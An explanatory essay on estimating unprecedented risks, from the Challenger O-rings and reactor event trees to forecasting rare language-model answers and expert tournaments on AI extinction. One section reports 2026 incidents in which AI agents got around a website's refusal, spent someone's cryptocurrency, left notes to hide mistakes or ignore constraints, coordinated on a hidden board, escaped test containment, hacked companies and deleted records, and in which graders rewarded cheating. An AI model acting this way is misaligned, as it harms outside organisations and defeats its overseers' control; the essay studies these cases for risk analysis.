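The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

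The 24 safe flights did little to settle this disagreement. A run that long had a 79 per cent chance of happening on the engineers' figure and was almost certain on the managers' figure, so it favoured the managers by only about 1.3 to 1. The loss of the 25th flight was much stronger evidence. An accident within 25 flights had a 22 per cent chance on the engineers' figure and a 0.025 per cent chance on the managers' figure, which favours the engineers by almost 900 to 1.

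But NASA had evidence besides the number of safe flights. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights, in one case through a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman thought NASA was misusing the term "safety factor." If an engineer designs a bridge to carry three times its expected load, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor. The designers had not expected the O-rings to erode, so any erosion meant that they didn't understand what was happening in the joint. NASA's formula for predicting the damage was little help, because some of the measurements used to derive it were twice what it predicted.

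A simple calculation shows how much the managers were assuming:

chance of losing a shuttle ≥ share of flights with erosion × chance that erosion destroys the shuttle

If erosion occurred on just one flight in ten, a total risk of 1 in 100,000 would require that erosion destroy the shuttle less than once in every 10,000 times it occurred. Twenty-four flights were too few to show that the rate was that low.

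Officials also changed the definition of failure, which can determine whether a record shows any failures at all. The Federal Aviation Administration treats a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure, and inspectors had found many such cracks in the shuttle's main engines. Feynman describes officials arguing that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

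NASA later estimated that the risk on the early shuttle flights had been around 1 in 10. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights because engineers had not dealt with its main causes. It later fell in steps, mostly after the losses of Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, and was almost ten times lower by the end of the program. Completing flights safely did little by itself to make the next one safer.

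The shuttle is a good reason to pay attention to precursors, but we now have the benefit of hindsight about which warning mattered. If NASA's later analysis is right, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low for the early flights. The engineers could tell from precursors that the managers were wrong, but not how large the risk was.

### From small asteroids to large ones

Researchers can sometimes estimate how often large events happen from how often small ones do, without modeling each step in between. Asteroids are the standard example. Most are fragments from collisions, which leave many small pieces for every large one, in fairly regular proportions.

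Suppose about four asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 1,000 tons of TNT, and that every tenfold increase in energy makes such explosions eight times rarer. These round figures are close to what satellites have observed. An explosion of 10 million tons, roughly the size of the one that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908, is four tenfold steps up the scale:

4 / 8⁴ ≈ 1/1,000 a year

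We can estimate from satellite records of small asteroid impacts that a large one should occur about every thousand years, even though the records cover a much shorter period. This extrapolation works because the same physical process produces small and large asteroids. Astronomers can also check the estimate by counting large asteroids with telescopes and by counting craters on the Moon.

### Forecasting a model's rare answers

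Researchers at Anthropic, the University of California, Berkeley, and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, have tried to make similar predictions about language models. A company might test a new model on a thousand requests before releasing it to people who will make billions, so a dangerous answer could easily appear only after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such answers from a small test in which the model gave none.

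Jones and colleagues' method relies on a model's ability to answer the same request differently each time. A request that the model refuses today may have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer on the next attempt. They call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. They measured it for each request in the test, so they could see how close the model had come to a harmful answer even when it refused.

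They then looked at the riskiest requests. As the number of requests grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise in a regular way. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only the riskiest 1 in *n* requests reach, then:

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* / *n*ᵏ

The constants *c* and *k* come from fitting a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test. In practice, the formula means that the logarithm shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In this invented example it shrinks by a third:

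| Riskiest requests | −log₁₀ of the probability | Chance of a harmful answer | How it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 requests would probably have produced no harmful answer, but the company could still infer from it that 100,000 requests would likely include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. Less effective requests can also be dangerous in large numbers. If a million requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one almost certainly will.

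Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which are now old, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests were too low 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

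They also predicted how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They gave the model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. The predictions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model that picks a worrying answer to a multiple-choice question won't necessarily act on it when it has a real task and real tools.

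Errors by factors of ten are large by most standards, but without this method we can infer much less from a test with no failures. If the model gives 1,000 safe answers, the rule of three only puts an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the average risk per request. It can't be used to estimate the risk from the worst request in the next 100,000.

The forecasts depend on later users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers learn from their failures and change tactics, or when people find new uses for a model. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from a thousand test requests to billions of real ones requires a factor of a million or more. They expect the method to work at that scale but lacked the resources to check.

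The asteroid and language-model forecasts work only if large or rare events arise by the same mechanism as small or common ones. If a new mechanism takes over at some point on the scale, the line fitted to small events can't predict events beyond that point. Chatbots' past mistakes may predict how often a chatbot will give someone harmful medical advice next year, but not how often AI systems will escape human control if that would require planning abilities that those chatbots lacked.

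### What AI agents did in 2026

Several events in 2026 look more like steps towards losing control of AI. They involved *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In one, a government website refused an agent's request for data, but the agent got around the restriction and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed records. In another, an agent paid for something with someone else's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned it.

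*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that during the training of one model, agents left notes advising their later selves to hide mistakes. In a separate training run, a newer model left notes 27 times telling itself to ignore its usual constraints. OpenAI publishes these cases under its own voluntary framework, so it can decide what to leave out.

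The most serious known case at OpenAI ended in July with an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that agents taking a cybersecurity test had been exchanging notes on a hidden message board since May, and eventually found a way onto the internet. Staff noticed and cleaned up the affected system, but two days later the agents got out again unnoticed. They broke into Hugging Face's network before staff shut them down. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal happened in June, during the same period.

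*OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers multiple escapes and break-ins at several companies, but it is a single entry in the OECD's monitor, so an incident count would not show most of what happened.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three cases of a model breaking into a real organisation's systems, and later a fourth. In each case the model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access. One model published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, and deleted records.

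Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

### Warning signs or engineering faults?

Many security specialists would blame the test setups. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called OpenAI's breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and later drew the same lesson from Anthropic's cases in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. In this view, companies gave powerful hacking tools to a program, failed to isolate it, and can prevent a repeat with precautions the industry has known for decades.

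Anthropic at first said much the same. TechSpot quotes it calling the events a "failure of operational security". Anthropic has also argued against seeing them as attempts to escape human control, because the models kept to the exercise they had been given, worked alone and didn't hide what they had done. They were also running without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's public products. Anthropic thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

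In September, however, Anthropic published a longer investigation and partly withdrew its first account. It had believed that the models attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. To test this, researchers restarted the models from various points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the harmful package, usually continued even as the signs that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

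Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted. It attacked much less often once researchers added hints that it did not have permission. An unreleased research model had stopped by itself after identifying the systems as real, but this was partly luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

A faulty setup also can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. The model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

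Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that OpenAI's automated grading taught agents to cheat more by rewarding them when they cheated successfully. In the hospital-data case, the AI model grading the agent's work marked some of the responses correct. If Bengio is right, a more capable model trained in the same way could cheat more successfully and on a larger scale. The same mechanism would then produce both small and large incidents, which is necessary for extrapolating from one to the other.

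An incident can be both an engineering fault and a precursor to a catastrophe. Every event on the NRC's list was both, though someone caught the fault or it did no lasting harm. The eroded O-rings were an engineering fault too. Calling the AI incidents engineering faults therefore doesn't show that they were harmless. It matters more how far each one got toward a catastrophe, and whether the remaining steps were likely to stop it.

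AI agents have completed some early steps towards loss of control. They got out of their test environments, entered other organisations' systems and in some cases went unnoticed for weeks. At OpenAI, they also cooperated with each other. However, they were still trying to finish tasks that people had set, and the published accounts don't show them establishing themselves beyond their developers' reach. These incidents provide almost no evidence about whether someone will use AI to start a pandemic.

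### What would tell them apart

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the closest AI equivalent to the NRC's scores. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has catalogued 44 cases and graded each on how far the agent went beyond its instructions and how much it deceived people. A higher grade means more oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, from routine checks up to an active investigation. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but METR thinks ordinary monitoring of the agents' logs could have caught all 44.

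METR's grades are not probabilities. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, assigned the finer scores, and the catalogue includes seven incidents involving that model. METR also can't rule out much worse cases that companies missed or did not disclose.

Turning such grades into probabilities would require something like the NRC's plant models. Suppose an escaped agent still had to get enough money and computing power to run elsewhere, and then survive a determined effort to shut it down. The escape would score 1 in 10,000 if each step had a 1 in 100 chance of success, but 1 in 10 if the chances were 1 in 2 and 1 in 5. The NRC's analysts can base their figures on decades of tests of pumps and generators, but nobody has comparable data for these two steps. METR judged that withstanding a serious shutdown effort was well beyond the abilities its agents had shown, but it drew mostly on models from the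 first half of 2026, and newer ones are more capable.

Exposure, the number of runs in which an incident could have happened, is easier to measure. The three incidents that Anthropic first found involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic later searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, but the number of records is a poor measure of exposure because most of the models in them probably had no internet access. Calculating a comparable rate for OpenAI's 19 cases would require the number of runs in which an agent could have done the same thing.

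Public records contain especially few near misses. Kumar and colleagues list 92 cases in which an AI agent failed without anyone attacking it, and 87 of these did real harm. Heinrich would have expected harmless cases to be far more common. They probably are, but when someone stops an agent just before it deletes a database, journalists have little to report. The NRC avoids this problem by requiring power companies to report faults that hurt nobody.

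Investigators also need to know why an agent acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep records of an agent's actions and reasoning, how they built and trained it, and the tools it used. With these records, outsiders could repeat Anthropic's experiment of restarting a model and changing one thing at a time. If an agent stops once someone corrects the setup or tells it plainly that it has no permission, the setup was probably the main problem. If it carries on, the model itself is at fault, and a better setup only prevents harm for now.

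When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time in one exercise, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. If this rate keeps falling as models become more capable, that would be evidence against the fear that these incidents will grow into catastrophes. But the newer models misbehaved only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

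Companies have made real incidents of this kind harder to cause. OpenAI, for example, has cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing. This is a sensible precaution, but it also gives the models fewer chances to cause an incident. If 2027 passes without another break-in from a test, the most likely explanation may be that the agents couldn't get out of the test environment, so the absence of break-ins would be little evidence that they had stopped trying.

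## How well estimates do for events without precedent

Nuclear engineers score a near miss using a model of everything else that would have had to go wrong to cause an accident. They build these models by *probabilistic risk assessment*, which breaks an accident into steps and combines the probabilities of each. Philosophers have divided the argument for an AI catastrophe into steps in a similar way, and other researchers have asked experts to estimate the probability directly. Each of these methods can produce a probability for an event that has never happened, and some of the estimates are now old enough to compare with what followed.

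### Multiplying chances in an event tree

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Suppose a reactor's main cooling pump stops about once in ten years. Either of two backup pumps can take over, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If neither starts, the operators still prevent damage nine times out of ten by flooding the reactor from a tank. The chance of damage in any year is then:

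1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

No plant could run long enough for engineers to observe this rate, but they can test pumps and watch operators in simulators to measure most of the inputs to the estimate.

The calculation multiplies 1/100 by 1/100 because it treats the two backup failures as unrelated. Suppose instead that one in ten of each pump's failures happens because the maintenance crew has packed both pumps with the wrong grease. Each pump still fails 1 time in 100, so engineers who test them one at a time won't notice anything. But the chance that both fail together is now:

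0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

This is eleven times the original 0.0001, and it makes damage to the reactor eleven times as likely.

| After the main pump stops | Independent failures | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| The first backup starts | Every 10 years | Every 10 years |
| Only the second backup starts | Every 1,000 years | Every 1,100 years |
| Both fail, but operators prevent damage | Every 110,000 years | Every 10,000 years |
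| The reactor is damaged | Every 1,000,000 years | Every 93,000 years |

The common outcomes hardly change, so years of ordinary operation would not reveal the problem. Engineers know about such *common causes* and include the ones they can think of, such as floods and fires. They might learn of others from an accident elsewhere. In a fleet of 100 of these reactors, both backups would fail together about once in 90 years with the shared fault and once in 1,000 years without it. Even one such failure would therefore be a good reason to doubt the original tree.

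### What the Reactor Safety Study missed

In 1975 the US government published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear power. It estimated that an American reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt in each year of operation. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compared this estimate with later experience in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. By their count, three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) had melted reactor cores in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, a rate of about 1 in 5,000, or four times the estimate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of about 1 in 2,000, or ten times the estimate.

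Bad luck is a possible but not very likely explanation for the gap. At the study's rate, 15,000 reactor-years had about a 4 per cent chance of including three or more such accidents. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the study covered American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike any of them. The United States has had one core melt in its power reactors. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one by now was roughly one in five, so the American record alone can't refute the estimate.

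The causes of the accidents are stronger evidence against the study. It had correctly ranked small leaks and operator error among the main dangers, and both were involved at Three Mile Island. But according to Benjamin and colleagues, that accident became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate instruments for diagnosing it, which the study had not included in its calculation. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions that no risk analysis then covered. Only Fukushima came from a danger that analysts had already recognised, though some would dispute this. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's figure. The engineers may therefore have been about right on the accidents they had thought of, but one accident is too few to be sure.

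### Overlooked risks in new rockets

In NASA-funded work, Benjamin and colleagues found the same problem in space programmes. They divided the early risk of several vehicles into the part engineers understood and the part they had overlooked or underrated. Total risk was about ten times the understood part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, five times for the space shuttle just before the Challenger accident, and three times for the American Atlas. The Delta rocket had almost no hidden risk at first. Its designers had started from the Thor, an older rocket that failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

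These ratios rely on hindsight. For the rockets, Benjamin and colleagues inferred the understood risk from later failure rates, not from predictions made before the first launch. Actual predictions could be much further from the true risk. One early analysis of the shuttle put the risk per flight at 1 in 35, and another put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The later reconstruction gives 1 in 12 for the first flight.

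Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin for overlooked risks to any calculated figure. The margin is zero for a system that has completed at least 125 flights and whose failure rate has levelled off. For new technology developed in extreme haste, with cost or schedule put well ahead of safety, it can be nine times the calculated risk. Many people would put AI near the hasty end of that scale, but nobody has a calculated risk of losing control of AI to add the margin to. The total risk of the early vehicles halved after about 40 flights because engineers investigated each failure and removed its cause.

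### Carlsmith's six steps

For AI, an analyst has to use judgement where a nuclear engineer would use pump tests. In the best-known attempt, a report first circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that can make plans, understand their own situation, and outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

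| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
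| Humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Critics can see from the table which of Carlsmith's estimates they dispute, but small differences at each step can change the total a lot. If each chance were ten percentage points higher, with the last step certain, the total would be 13 per cent. If each were ten points lower, it would be 1.6 per cent. Carlsmith asked outside reviewers for their own figures, and their totals ranged from far below 1 per cent to above 50 per cent.

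Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages makes the final estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him roughly even odds at each, which put his overall chance at about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. A candidate who survives the first few stages has shown unexpected strength, so the odds at the later ones should rise. Similarly, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, people's defences would have proved weaker than expected, and a permanent loss of control would be more likely than it looks today. Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to allow for this, but it is hard to imagine such a world well enough to estimate them correctly.

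The six steps also describe only one route to catastrophe. They leave out, for example, a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, so even a perfect estimate would not cover the total risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also still applies, because the product of six subjective probabilities is itself subjective.

Events can nevertheless show that some of the figures are wrong. AI agents now do research and break into computer systems, so the first step looks much more likely than 65 per cent. If the first two steps are now certain and the rest are unchanged, the total is about 10 per cent. Damage of $1 trillion by systems seeking power would confirm the fourth step. But only the catastrophe could prove that the fifth step was possible, and no number of safe years before 2070 could rule it out.

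### A tournament on human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve forecasters' judgements by having them argue with one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. The rest were *superforecasters*, people with very good records at predicting political and economic events, mostly over short periods. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing, and could win prizes for good explanations.

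Hadshar and the institute wrote up the AI results, including the median answers. In the tournament, extinction caused by AI meant that AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Risk from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
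| Causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

After months of discussion, few people had changed their minds, and the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. But both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the best forecasters, so for questions about dates after 2030 the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. The top-scoring fifth of each group gave lower risks of extinction, with medians of 0.088 per cent for superforecasters and 0.24 per cent for experts. Their figures would deserve more weight if they were also better at predicting events. But superforecasters scored higher because they were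 better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. The method also can't expose a mistake that everyone shares, because someone who makes the same mistake will predict the others' answers well.

History offers a rough check on the tournament's figures for catastrophes of all kinds. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists eleven events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. It estimates that events killing 10 per cent happen about once in 500 years, which implies a 14 per cent chance of one between 2022 and 2100. The superforecasters put the chance from all causes at 9 per cent, which is fairly close, although they counted only catastrophes in which the deaths occurred within five years.

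But the historical rate doesn't show how much of the total to attribute to AI. The post points out that no new technology has yet directly caused a catastrophe on this scale, and treats this as a reason not to assume that the next one will. It adds that some past causes, such as germs and invasive species, do enormous harm because they copy themselves and adapt, and that AI systems can do both. This is a reason to take AI more seriously than most inventions, but it doesn't provide an estimate of AI's share.

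### How the forecasts have done so far

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, including four on AI. Three were about how well language models would do on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

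| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on the reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results depended on how quickly AI was improving in general, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Multiplying the chances in each column would make all four results together about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', but that treats the results as independent, which was the mistake with the backup pumps.

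The forecasters were sometimes too optimistic about technology as well as too pessimistic. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though still no better than extending the trend.

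More recent forecasts of AI have had similar problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

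Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and others look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which people forecast AI test results for the end of 2025. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the actual best score was 40.7 per cent. Forecasts for most of the other tests were fairly close, but respondents underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points.

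The problem also affects AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best of them now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly". In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5 per cent.

### Why forecasting progress is different from forecasting catastrophe

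The experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters and gave higher estimates of extinction, but the tournament's data don't show that those higher estimates are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero.

Different expectations about progress don't seem to explain most of the disagreement about extinction, either. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour or would transform the world as much as if it could. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent. Without the assumption, their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.225 per cent. The experts' figure rose from 2 to 6 per cent. (The unconditional figures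 differ from those above because not everyone answered the later survey.) Superforecasters who now accept that AI is advancing faster than they expected therefore have a reason to raise their estimates. But even on the survey's assumption, the experts' figure was six times theirs, because the two groups also disagree about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond.

People's responses to AI are harder to predict than its test scores. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected language models to become chatbots and then agents, and was roughly right about the cost of training them. But he expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, and neither developed as he described. He later contributed to the *AI 2027* scenario, which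 has been roughly on track about technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026.

A forecaster can often predict a benchmark score by extending a line on a graph, and finds out within a year or two whether the prediction was right. A catastrophe would depend on whether governments act on warnings, whether companies slow down, and whether defences work, and none of these has a trend to extend. A forecaster who is excellent at predicting when AI will be able to design a virus could therefore know little about whether anyone will release one.

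Officials also need *conditional* forecasts, such as how much a safety law would reduce the risk if it passed. Alexander reports that the AI forecasters available about a year before he wrote did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are now testing forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. In principle, they could replay a game thousands of times to measure how often a rare disaster happens and check forecasts against the result. Nobody can check real-world forecasts this way, and skill at forecasting the game might not carry over to real events.

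The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have confirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. The answer will again mostly test forecasts of AI progress. If AI has not killed a tenth of humanity by 2030, that will hardly show which group forecast better, because superforecasters gave this outcome a 99.99 per cent chance and experts 99.65 per cent.

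### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues, who warned that a tiny risk figure may matter less than the chance of a mistake in the argument behind it, also give a formula for correcting such figures. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument for the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe *if* the argument is sound, and this is all that a risk report can calculate. Suppose a report gives it as 1 in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The corrected risk is:

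(1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The risk is now a thousand times what the report calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the calculation more precise would achieve almost nothing, so readers would do better to look for errors in the argument.

Ord and colleagues judge how likely an error is by considering separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculations are correct. Simple slips are common even when lives are at stake. Hospital studies suggest that staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because some of its software used imperial units and some used metric. A 1 in 1,000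 chance of a serious flaw therefore looks optimistic for a long technical report.

Allowing for mistakes will almost always raise a calculated risk of 1 in a billion, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. With an estimate like Carlsmith's 5 per cent, the correction could go either way. Allowing for mistakes matters more for the superforecasters' estimate of a 1 in a million chance that AI will cause extinction by 2030. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that their reasoning is unsound, and the experts' figure of 0.02 per cent is right in that case, the risk becomes about 3 in a million.

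A second, independent argument for safety can bring the estimated risk back down. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1 time in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the corrected risk falls to about 2 in a billion. But it falls this far only if the arguments don't share an assumption that could be wrong. As evidence that the particle colliders were safe, physicists had both theoretical arguments and the survival of the Moon and stars, though they needed some theory to interpret that survival.

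The formula follows from the rules of probability, but its inputs can easily be wrong. Researchers can study how often published calculations contain serious errors. They have no comparable record of how often catastrophes occur when a safety argument is flawed, so P(X|not A) is a guess. If the readers in the first example had guessed 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the corrected risk would have been 2 in a billion. The correction gives good reason to distrust a very small risk estimate, but it can't reliably produce an accurate one.

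### Pricing disasters that have not happened

An analyst can't correct the estimate for a danger that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make the list of dangers longer. One group would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who decide how much to charge for covering a risk, would then estimate each story's probability over a given period and the damage it would do. An agency would combine the results, publish them and commission the next story.

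One of their examples is a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a cheap nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through New York subway cars on a winter morning. Suppose the underwriters give attacks of this kind a 1 in 500 chance each year and expect them to cost $100 billion:

average yearly loss = 1/500 × $100 billion = $200 million

The agency adds this $200 million to the averages for the other scenarios and for disasters that have already happened. Someone who looks only at past disasters would leave all of it out. If analysts without such a programme had a 1 in 4 chance of thinking of the attack themselves, they would leave out $150 million on average.

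Carpenter and colleagues prove that adding scenarios makes the estimate more complete, but they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' figures, not the true risk. They allow for errors in the underwriters' damage estimates but assume that these average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overestimate or underestimate damage, adding scenarios won't correct the bias. Carpenter and colleagues admit that there is "no reality check" without a catastrophe.

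The proposal is modelled on terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate what they would lose if, for example, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. It specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers can answer because they know which buildings and workers they cover nearby. But they are asked mainly to estimate losses, not how likely such an attack is. The exercise is therefore a precedent for estimating the losses from an AI catastrophe, which is the easier half of the proposal. Estimating the likelihood is harder because insurers have no policy records that show it.

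Keeping the writers and underwriters apart could still help. The writers have to make a disaster vivid, and Yudkowsky warned that vivid detail can make a story seem more probable than it is. Underwriters with no stake in the story can give it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain exaggerated fears, but acknowledge that it won't work if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers.

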